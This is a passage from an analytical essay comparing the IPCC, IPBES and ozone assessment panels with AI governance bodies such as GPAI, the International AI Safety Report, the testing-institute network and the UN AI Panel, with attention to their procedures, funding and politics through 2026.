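The IPCC is the most elaborate attempt to get all three qualities at once. Its members are governments, which meet as a plenary and decide by consensus. Three working groups of scientists cover the physical climate, the effects of climate change, and ways of limiting it. A round of reports goes through these steps:

1. **Outline.** Scientists draft a list of chapters and topics, and governments agree it. For the current round, the seventh, they did so at Hangzhou in China in February 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025).
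2. **Authors.** Governments, observer organisations and members of the IPCC's elected scientific leadership, the Bureau, nominate experts. The Bureau then chooses among them. The authors are unpaid.
3. **Drafts and review.** Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments on the second. Governments then comment once more, mainly on the summary for policymakers.
4. **Approval.** Government delegates go through the summary line by line with the authors in the room. They accept the underlying chapters as a whole, without editing them.
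5. **Synthesis.** A final report combines the findings of all three groups, and its summary goes through line-by-line approval too.

Governments therefore have most control at the beginning and end of an assessment. In between, the authors decide what the evidence shows. During approval, the authors can refuse any wording that the chapters don't support, although they sometimes adjust a chapter afterwards to match the summary.

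The Berlin session of April 2014, on limiting emissions, shows what governments will refuse to accept. The draft summary contained graphs that grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing fastest in the middle-income group. Several of the countries concerned objected that the grouping might be used against them in treaty negotiations, and the graphs were removed. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter behind the section on international cooperation, complained publicly that delegates would accept that section only after almost three-quarters of its text had been cut, and that objections from one or two countries were sometimes enough to remove a sentence.

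The deleted material still remained in the longer, public documents. Governments could keep an unwelcome finding out of the thirty or so pages that ministers and journalists read, but they could not add a finding of their own or make the authors withdraw one.

### The glacier error

Line-by-line approval did not prevent the IPCC's most embarrassing mistake, which was in a chapter and not in the summary that governments approve. The IPCC's 2007 report on the effects of climate change stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Large glaciers cannot melt nearly that fast. The authors had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Reviewers questioned the passage, but the authors did not address their comments.

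When the Indian government published a paper in late 2009 that doubted such rapid melting, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, made matters worse by dismissing it as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. In March, Pachauri and the UN secretary-general asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures.

The review, published that August, judged the assessment process successful overall but found the management too weak for an organisation under such scrutiny. It recommended an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy, stronger enforcement of the rules on reviewers' comments and on sources that were not peer-reviewed, and more careful language about uncertainty. By the end of 2011 the IPCC had adopted most of these changes, together with a procedure for correcting errors. It did not appoint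 the executive director that the review recommended.

The repair seems to have worked. Governments approved the next round of reports in 2013 and 2014 and drew on it for the Paris Agreement. But the test was fairly easy, because the mistake concerned one sentence in a volume of nearly a thousand pages, was absent from the summary, and had no bearing on the main conclusions. The episode is still useful because outsiders with no stake in the IPCC did the review, and the panel then changed its rules, which any later author or critic could cite.

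### Ozone and biodiversity

Scholars usually name the ozone panels as the most effective environmental assessments, and governments don't approve these panels' summaries line by line. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires its members to review the controls at least every four years using expert assessments. One panel covers the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss, and a third technology and economics. Many of the third panel's members come from companies that made or used the chemicals.

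The technology panel answered narrow questions, such as whether a factory could clean circuit boards without CFCs, the main group of ozone-destroying chemicals. Often only industry engineers knew the answers. The treaty's members could then act quickly, because they can tighten limits on a chemical already listed without ratifying a new agreement. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs in rich countries by 2000. In 1992, after new assessments of the damage and the substitutes, they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

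| | IPCC | IPBES | Ozone panels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | All of climate change | Biodiversity, one topic or region at a time, plus a global report | A short list of chemicals and their effects |
| Time for a round | Five to seven years | About three years | Up to four years |
| Governments approve the summary line by line | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main user | UN climate talks | Biodiversity convention | Montreal Protocol |

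It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the panels. Only a few companies made CFCs, and some of them had substitutes to sell. Once controls were coming, a manufacturer had good reason to help set a deadline that would also bind its competitors. Replacing fossil fuels costs far more and threatens the main export of several countries, so an equally good climate panel would have had less effect. I'd guess that the treaty and the cheap substitutes explain most of the success, and that the panels let governments move much faster than they would have dared to on their own.

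The choice of cases further weakens the comparison. The National Academies' *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), a review for the American government, left out past panels that lacked adequate documentation, and failed panels probably leave less of it.

IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, is closer to the IPCC. Governments founded it in 2012, and Germany hosts the secretariat in Bonn. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments help define its questions and approve its summaries, while experts remain responsible for the evidence. This arrangement avoids the mistake of the Global Biodiversity Assessment. IPBES's best-known finding, from 2019, is that about a million species are threatened with extinction. Negotiators cited its work before agreeing new global targets in 2022. IPBES shows that a panel covering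 one topic at a time can keep government approval and still finish an assessment in about half the time the IPCC takes.

### Six meetings without a timetable

In January 2024 the IPCC's members discussed replacing its next big assessment with a series of shorter reports on specific topics. They chose the usual format instead, and since then they have been unable to agree when the assessment's reports should appear.

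The dispute is about the "global stocktake" under the Paris Agreement, a review of collective progress that ends at a climate summit in late 2028. Many rich countries and many of the poor countries most exposed to climate change want all three reports out by then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest voices for publishing the second and third reports later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They argue that a compressed schedule would make it harder for developing countries to take part. At Addis Ababa in October 2026 the sixth meeting in a row failed to settle the matter. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options left on the table:

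| Option | Physical science | Effects and adaptation | Limiting emissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even under the two fastest options, only the first report would be ready by then, and the other reports would be in time only for the political talks at the end of the year. So hurrying would add less relevance than one would expect from the dispute.

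Relevance and legitimacy conflict here much as Cash and colleagues describe, but governments can also use legitimacy as an excuse. A person who attended the 2024 meeting told Carbon Brief that most of the resistance came from Saudi Arabia, China and India, and Saudi Arabia, as a major oil exporter, has obvious reasons to want less science at a climate summit. The complaint about capacity is still partly true. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that some members with limited resources stayed away from the March 2026 session because the timetable was not on its provisional agenda. I can't tell how much of the opposition is sincere, but under the consensus rule the outcome is the same either way.

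Money became part of the same dispute, since nobody can budget for reports without knowing when they are due. On 4 December 2026 a resumed online session agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, calling the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. The budget only permits spending. The money comes from voluntary contributions, and the United States had usually been the largest donor.

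American delegates skipped the IPCC's Hangzhou session in February 2025. On 7 January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, IPBES and the UN climate convention. The convention is a treaty, which a country leaves by giving a year's formal notice. The IPCC has no treaty of its own, and any member of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization can join. For the IPCC, the order meant in practice that the government would stop attending and paying, and a later president could reverse it by sending a delegation.

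The IPCC found it harder to replace American money than American authors. In 2025, when their government would not nominate scientists, American universities formed an alliance to do so through an observer organisation, the American Geophysical Union. Americans had stayed at IIASA after 1982 in the same way, when a private academy took over the seat. This doesn't help federal scientists whose employer forbids them to take part. When Trump cut the American contribution in 2017, Britain doubled its payment and Emmanuel Macron promised that Europe would cover the whole shortfall. After the second American cut, other donors had not closed the gap by October 2026, when Carbon Brief reported that the IPCC faced a "serious funding crisis". In November, scientists working on the reports warned about both the money and the timetable in an open letter (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks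 Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*).

The IPCC meets two of the tests set out earlier. It has survived the departure of a major power and kept rival blocs' scientists at work. It is doing badly on the first test because it has no agreed schedule to keep.

### Does consensus make the findings too cautious?

Critics of the IPCC say that a text that hundreds of scientists and every government can accept will understate the danger. Their usual example is the 2007 report's sea-level projection, a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, which left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea. The next report, in 2013, was able to include some of that acceleration and projected 26 to 82 centimetres.

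The example supports the charge of caution, but it doesn't show that governments were to blame. The scientists left out the ice because they had no model of it that they trusted, and they warned readers of the omission. Scientists who need to agree with each other tend to drop whatever they can't yet quantify, even without diplomats present. In Berlin, by contrast, governments removed findings that the scientists considered well established. Abolishing line-by-line approval could prevent such removals, but scientists would still tend to leave out what they can't quantify.

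Word-by-word approval has a mixed record of holding governments to a text. Defenders argue that it is worth the drawbacks because governments can't easily disown what they have accepted this way. Governments approved a special report on 1.5 °C of warming in October 2018, but approval plainly didn't bind all of them in any strong sense. Two months later, at a climate summit in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

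The reply finds more support in court. In 2019 the Dutch supreme court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020, relying heavily on IPCC findings that the Dutch government had not disputed. Yet the crucial figure came from a chapter of the 2007 report, not from the summary that governments had approved line by line. This suggests to me that a government's general acceptance of the process matters more than its approval of each sentence, and general acceptance is much easier to get.

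### What AI panels can borrow

The IPCC's full procedure is too slow for an AI panel to copy. A panel that had agreed its outline in 2020 and then kept to the IPCC's pace would have planned its chapters before ChatGPT existed and would be publishing them about now. The UN AI Panel already differs greatly from the IPCC, since it reports every year and has no plenary of governments above it. A new body should probably settle on short reports from the start, because the IPCC's members rejected short reports once they were used to long ones.

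Letting governments help choose the questions is worth keeping. It takes little independence from the scientists and makes governments less likely to ignore the report, as they largely did the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Governments can also comment on drafts, as long as the authors decide the final text and publish their replies. I would drop line-by-line approval because it is slow and gives every member a veto over the summary, and no AI treaty yet has negotiators who need an agreed text. The correction procedure that the IPCC adopted after the glacier error takes little effort, and an annual report written in a hurry will need it more than the IPCC does.

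The ozone panels' use of industry experts is their most tempting feature to copy and the hardest to transfer to AI. AI companies hold much of the evidence, as chemical companies did. But the chemical companies' engineers mostly had to judge whether substitutes worked, often when their employers already expected to switch, whereas an AI company's staff would have to judge whether a product their employer sells is dangerous. Companies would have more reason to be candid if a regulator were going to impose the same rules on all of them, which is roughly what the Montreal Protocol did.

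In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) called for independent evaluation combined with tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. Under such a system, an AI panel could let a few members inspect confidential test results and publish only their conclusions. The panel would gain relevance but lose some credibility, because outside reviewers could not check the work.

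Jackson and colleagues also found no consensus on the best methods for modelling AI risk. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail, but there is no such bounded list for a general-purpose AI system. The ozone panels could tell governments how much damage a given limit would prevent. If governments asked an AI panel how much harm a safety rule would prevent, the panel would, for now, often have to report several incompatible estimates and explain why they differ, which a procedure built around consensus is badly suited to do.

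## What became of the AI bodies that Western governments hosted?

In 2018, Canada held the presidency of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and proposed an International Panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. France took over the presidency in 2019 and put the plan to the other leaders at the Biarritz summit, where every member except the United States supported it.

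Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) gives the fullest outside account of what happened next. Canada and France regarded the panel as a check on the free-market American approach to AI, which helps explain why Washington at first resisted it. But Donald Trump's first administration joined as a founding member in 2020, partly to influence how the body developed and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. It wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change, so the panel became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The Americans also wanted the OECD to host it and suggested the OECD's 2019 AI principles as its foundation. GPAI began work in 2020 with 15 members, not including China.

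### Why GPAI did not stay separate

Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, but they accepted the OECD as a convenient legal home. Two expert centres, in Montreal and Paris, oversaw working groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Together, these groups formed an expert body that was supposed to do for AI what the IPCC's authors do for the climate. Canada and France therefore organised nearly all the substantive work, and the other members had little reason to regard it as theirs.

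This design also made GPAI hard to fund. A government can easily contribute to an international organisation such as the OECD, but it can hardly fund a centre that belongs to another government. To attract members, the founders had let them expect small, voluntary or in-kind contributions. Uncertain funding led to high staff turnover. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. The American AI safety institute alone had more than that for 2024/2025, so GPAI's members could have funded it if they had wanted its work enough.

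They also disagreed about the purpose of the work. Many experts joined believing they would recommend policies. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that officials would make policy elsewhere, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. Brookings blames this confusion for the experts' frustration and for "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD and its own expert group produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents. In Brookings' view, GPAI's clearest success was diplomatic. Its membership nearly doubled in four years, to 29, and came to include Argentina, Brazil and Senegal.

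Brookings clearly favours the OECD, and it published this review two months after the two bodies announced their merger, when the benefits were still forecasts. But the official reasons for the merger are consistent with the review's account. OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024) cites more efficient processes, lower costs and less duplication. The OECD had been running one secretariat for GPAI and another for its own AI work, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024).

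Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau discussed GPAI's future privately at the G7 summit in June 2024. On 3 July, ministers in New Delhi announced that GPAI would become an OECD programme and keep its name. The merged body's 44 members are the OECD's 38 and six countries that had belonged only to GPAI (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore). The OECD (2024) said it would welcome developing and emerging economies that commit to its recommendation on AI. Admission requires consensus, so a single member could keep China out. The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo still work with the partnership, but their own governments fund them and decide what they do.

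GPAI's awkward funding rules probably mattered less than the lack of a definite user for its reports. No negotiators were waiting for them, as climate negotiators wait for the IPCC's, and GPAI's members had never agreed on what the reports should contain. By the time of the merger, Britain had also taken over GPAI's original purpose. When ministers acknowledged the risks of advanced AI systems in particular, in the declaration that GPAI (2024) adopted in New Delhi, Britain had already commissioned a scientific report on those risks.

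### A summit that changes hosts

The British government commissioned that report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit was the first in a series of leaders' meetings, each with a different host. The meetings' official names show how their emphasis has changed.

| Summit | Official name | Host's emphasis | Edition of the International AI Safety Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
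| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks from the most advanced systems | Commissioned |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Interim version |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Innovation and investment | First full edition |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Access to AI and its benefits for poorer countries | Second edition |
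| Geneva, 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | International law and fundamental rights | Uncertain |

The series changed direction most sharply in Paris, where Vice-president JD Vance told the meeting that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, a remark that Axios (2025) quoted again in a preview of the Delhi meeting. China signed the closing declaration, which according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. The United States refused to sign, as did Britain, which had started the series to promote safety.

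Observers disagree about who changed the agenda. According to a commentary in The Straits Times, Macron did the most to set the tone because he was keen to show off French companies, but it was mainly American pressure that pushed talk of risk into side rooms. The timing weakens the second claim. Trump's second administration had been in office for only three weeks when the summit opened, and France had chosen the name and planned most of the programme long before. American pressure is a better explanation for the missing signature than for the agenda.

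Attitudes were changing elsewhere too. Lawfare describes the G7's statements on AI as moving from early enthusiasm to growing concern about safety, then back to a message about prosperity. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* notes that the European Union backed away from its strictest proposals around the time of the Paris meeting, and that competition between states and the release of powerful open models such as China's DeepSeek-R1 had widened the divisions. A different host in February 2025 would have faced the same pressures, but might not have had national champions of its own to promote.

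India's priorities are clear from the foreword that its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote for the second edition of the safety report. He accepts that safety and security remain critical but ties them to inclusion, fair access to computing power and data, and the readiness of institutions in poorer countries. Switzerland will change the subject again at the Geneva summit. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that the summit is to concentrate on international law and that President Guy Parmelin has urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers do not control the governance of AI. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they had picked the name to suggest inclusivity and neutrality (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026).

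Some event planning carries over from one host to the next. The Swiss government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) records that Switzerland worked closely with India on its preparations and had secured the funding by January 2026, three weeks before Parmelin confirmed in New Delhi that Geneva would be the host. Switzerland will in turn work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. But a new host inherits no research programme or scientific staff, and it may not care about the questions its predecessor's experts were working on.

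The safety report avoided this problem because its secretariat stayed in Britain while the summit moved. Brookings suggested in 2024 that the institutions around bodies with a rotating presidency act as a kind of secretariat for them, and the safety report is a good example. Rotation has helped the report in one respect, because each host has a reason to promote it and officially welcome it. India's minister might not have written a foreword for a British report if India had not been about to hold the summit. Switzerland and the Emirates, the next two hosts, both nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition, so they already have some stake in the work.

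The summits' agenda broadened after Bletchley, but the safety report dropped several topics in 2026, which made it less relevant to the summits. A minister who came to New Delhi to discuss access to computing power would have found that the main scientific document dealt largely with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

According to Yoshua Bengio in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, thirty countries, the European Union and the UN mandated the report at Bletchley. Bengio became its chair and named the IPCC as the inspiration. The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, announced it in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) and shares the administrative work with the British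 government.

The procedure is much simpler than the IPCC's. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of more than thirty people under the chair, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to three sets of reviewers:

- an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate;
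- a group of senior advisers, mostly well-known academics;
- representatives of companies and civil society.

Over 100 experts contributed to the report. The 2026 advisory panel had nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, but its job was only to give technical feedback. The writers, led by the chair, had full discretion over the content and adopted the comments they thought appropriate. The report recommends no policies.

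No government can therefore strike out a sentence, as several did to the IPCC's summary in Berlin. The safety report can also appear every year, while the IPCC's members cannot agree on a timetable. But the safety report lacks the commitment that government approval is supposed to bring. According to a disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of the governments that supported it. A government that "backs" the report does little more than nominate an adviser and let the country's name appear in it.

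The secretariat has nine named staff at the AI Security Institute, the British government's centre for testing advanced AI, and five at Mila. The British government also set the procedures, and the 2026 edition is Crown copyright. For readers in Beijing or Washington, the main assurance of independence is Bengio's authority over the text as chair, so their trust depends heavily on his reputation. He now also co-chairs the UN AI Panel.

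After the first edition, the writers added shorter updates because a yearly report was too slow to keep up with AI. The first came out in October 2025, and the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025). According to the 2026 edition, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew in a year from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. Later models can complete much longer tasks.

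The other change was a narrower scope. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, the 2026 edition kept to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. Bengio says this was because careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and because the UN AI Panel would cover the broader concerns. A third reason may be that there was more to report. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that some of the concerns "were only theoretical until this year".

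### The missing American name

The United States backed the first edition, which named its Department of Commerce, but declined to back the second. Bengio confirmed this when the second edition came out in February 2026, and said American officials had commented on earlier drafts before declining to sign the final one. China backed both editions. The Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment, and no official reason is known.

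The first edition appeared nine days after Trump's second inauguration, so Joe Biden's administration had done almost all of the American work on it. Trump's officials had their first real choice with the second edition.

One possible explanation is that the Americans disliked the content. They had read at least some of it, since they commented on the drafts, and a report about the dangers of advanced AI is an obvious target for an administration whose vice-president had mocked worry about safety. Another is that they were leaving international bodies in general, having just left the IPCC. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in February 2026, the month the second edition appeared, the same Department of Commerce was taking part in another international AI forum and publicising its role.

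The refusal did little damage to the report itself. Nine of the writers worked at American universities, among them Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it. The safety report's writers had never needed a government nomination, so they did not have to find a substitute for one, as American climate scientists at the IPCC did. The report did not depend on American money either. The refusal did reduce its legitimacy, and perhaps its access to what American officials have learned from their own tests of unreleased models.

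China participated in the second edition much less than its government's backing suggests. A Chinese nominee sat on the advisory panel, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers. But the writing team included only one person from a Chinese organisation, Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI, and none of the 18 companies that reviewed the report was Chinese. Americans contributed a great deal of work, although their government did not support the report. The second edition therefore passes the test of keeping active participants from rival blocs, but only just on the Chinese side.

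Its schedule has held up well so far. It also survived a change of government in its host state. Rishi Sunak's Conservatives commissioned it, and the Labour government that replaced them in July 2024 published both full editions. A third edition is less certain. Bengio pledged continued support for this kind of reporting at a session in New Delhi, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), and the British minister warmly praised the work in the foreword to the second edition. Neither statement includes a commitment to fund another edition.

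### Ten institutes and a new name

The United States did not leave one forum, a network of government bodies that test AI. It convened the network in November 2024, under President Biden. China has never belonged to the network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began dropping "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February and added a team on criminal misuse. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* treats this change as part of a wider retreat by governments and technology companies from preventive regulation. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In December, after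 a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, the network itself became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to "evolving priorities" and announces that Britain will coordinate the network. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported the change as one in a series. There is no direct evidence that the United States demanded it, but the US had renamed its own institute six months earlier, and Trump's first administration had objected to GPAI's original name. Dropping "safety" may well have been a small concession to keep the network's largest member.

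In February 2026 the network issued its first publication under the new name, a list of eight points its members agreed on. The points, as set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, are sensible and unlikely to be controversial. An evaluator should know why it is running a test, describe its methods so that others can repeat them, check the results for errors and consider how a system behaves in different languages.

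The accompanying open questions show that members and companies had not agreed whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. They were also unsure how much to publish, since a detailed account of a dangerous capability may help someone reproduce it. Singapore's institute has since written a paper on testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them, Canada's on disclosure, and France's on what evaluators should do first when money and time are short. No institute has written such a paper on risk models.

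In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first formal guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who test models for governments or businesses, and it covers tests that a computer can grade.

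The guidance covers the steps of a test in order. The evaluator first settles the purpose, such as comparing two models, and then defines exactly what to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The evaluator then chooses an existing set of test questions, or benchmark. A benchmark is useless for comparing models if they all get nearly everything right, and misleading if the questions were in a model's training data. The next step is to decide how to word the questions. If the aim is to learn the most a model can do, using the same wording for every model may be unfair, because one of them may fail only because it needed a better prompt. But the grading should always be the same. Another AI model often does the grading, so the guidance recommends checking a sample of its grades against human judgement.

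This advice is useful because two institutes that test the same model differently may reach different results and not know why. But the guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or studies of whether a model helps people do things they could not do otherwise. It mostly leaves tests of AI agents to other publications, and it does not explain how to interpret results. So it will help an evaluator measure what a model knows about chemistry, but not whether a novice could use the model to make a weapon. Members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

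### Did narrow work keep the Americans in?

The network's focus on technical questions may have helped keep the United States in, much as a focus on seismology kept the superpowers together in the Group of Scientific Experts, but the American government's own explanation also cites national interests. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the Department of Commerce standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also says that the emerging consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work and that CAISI will keep arguing for American interests.

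Those political reasons for doing technical work seem well founded, because the July guidance builds mainly on a draft that NIST wrote. A government that can make its own document the international starting point has a good reason to keep attending. China's absence makes this easier, since nobody at the meetings is likely to propose a competing Chinese draft.

The safety report helps to test the explanation because it also became narrower before its second edition. It dropped bias and environmental effects, and Trump's officials were unlikely to object to either cut, but the United States still declined to back it. The narrower report dealt with danger, and it had Chinese advisers and a chair whose text no government could change. The network's text was also narrow, but it dealt with measurement and was written without China, largely from American material.

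GPAI supports the same conclusion. Its subject was very broad, yet Trump's first administration joined because it hoped to shape the body and isolate China. The administration did insist that GPAI should produce practical tools and leave policy to governments, so limits on the work were part of the agreement even then. But all three decisions are consistent with the US having influence over the text and China being absent, while a narrow subject fits only one of them well.

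Attendance is a weaker commitment than any of these. In July 2026 the United States sent an adviser from the White House science office to the UN's dialogue on AI governance, a broad forum that includes China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes this as working-level participation, with a speech about adoption and economic growth. Washington is evidently willing to attend and speak at a forum it does not control, but that does not mean it would endorse the results.

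Three cases, all under one president, cannot show which condition matters most, and officials may have had reasons they never gave. The cases do suggest that technical work helps but is not enough. The American position would be much harder to predict if the network concluded in its next guidance that American models were failing an agreed test, or if China applied to join.

### One British office

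Both surviving forums depend on the AI Security Institute, which supplies most of the report's secretariat and coordinates the network. It also has formal agreements with CAISI and Singapore's institute, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and shares information on AI with Britain's security partners. Relying on one institute is efficient because it knows the people and the evidence, but one decision in London could interrupt both forums.

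Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, made such a decision in July 2026, when he abolished the department that had housed the institute and moved the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Peers in the House of Lords asked what would happen in the meantime. One peer, Lionel Tarassenko, warned that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, which he called "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. A minister replied that AI would have more weight in government than before and that the minister responsible for it would attend cabinet.

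The move may well protect the institute's budget, since the prime minister wants Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to produce an international agreement on human control of AI, and good evidence would help. But the institute, which prepares an independent report on the dangers of AI, is now in the same office as a new AI taskforce whose job, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, is to unlock AI's potential for growth. The chair's discretion over the report's text therefore matters more than it did when the secretariat was in an ordinary department.

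The American partner, CAISI, is the network's most influential member and is even less settled. Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reports that by November 2026 CAISI had no leader and was being drawn closer to the White House. At the time, the network was due to start work on its guidance for testing AI agents, and its coordinator was in the middle of a reorganisation.

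## How does the UN AI Panel seek independence and acceptance?

The International AI Safety Report and the network of testing institutes both rely on a few government offices in London and Washington. The UN AI Panel has no such host states, because it belongs to an organisation of 193 countries. The General Assembly founded it by consensus on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. A year earlier, governments had promised such a panel in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. They wanted a panel that no government or company could steer, but many also wanted a say in its work.

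### What the resolution settled

In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments asked the panel for an annual summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The members assess existing research, and their findings should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Between reports, they can issue thematic briefs on single subjects when they think it necessary.

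The panel is barred from covering military AI, and this restriction grew firmer during the negotiations. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Global Digital Compact. By 17 July 2025, the draft applied the limit to all the panel's activities. IIASA also avoided military subjects, but military and civilian uses are harder to separate in AI, since a system that finds flaws in software is useful to an army, a criminal and the company that wrote the software.

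On procedure the resolution is much thinner:

| Subject | Settled | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 40 experts for three years, at most two with the same nationality or affiliation, no UN employees | How to replace a member who resigns |
| Leaders | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs | What powers they have |
| Conflicts of interest | Members disclose financial, professional and personal interests before and after appointment | Who examines the disclosures, whether the public sees them, when a member must step aside |
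| Reports | One a year, plus briefs | How to choose evidence, review drafts and record disagreement |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which must be public | How much the panel can count on |

Candidates also had to commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing, so a member who contributes only their reputation is breaking a condition of appointment. The Assembly may decide in 2027 whether to continue the panel's terms of reference, although the first members' terms last until February 2029.

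### The dispute over a link to governments

Many of these gaps exist because governments could not agree. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments settled for a vague resolution out of political expediency. Developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, and more influence over nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar division. Many developing countries stressed sovereignty and states' right to shape the panel, while many Western countries preferred independent experts chosen on merit.

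Both sides had interests at stake. A panel chosen purely on merit would draw heavily on countries with rich universities and AI companies, and developing countries had distrusted the early IPCC because of a similar imbalance. Western governments could point to the IPCC's approval sessions as a warning against letting officials influence the text.

In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed, as a compromise, an Advisory Council that could amend the panel's reports and would have to approve them, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. The council was meant to win political support without giving anyone a veto. Governments adopted nothing similar, and no government approves the text of the reports, so richer countries got most of what they wanted on that issue. Developing countries did better on membership, because the resolution requires geographical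 balance and "due consideration" of governments' nominations.

Both sides wanted to keep big technology companies and the United Nations at a distance. UN agencies compete for donors' money and for responsibility over AI. According to Oweke, governments therefore wanted UN staff to handle only administration and logistics. They were also unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) and asked for staff from across the UN system instead.

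### From 2,600 candidates to 40 members

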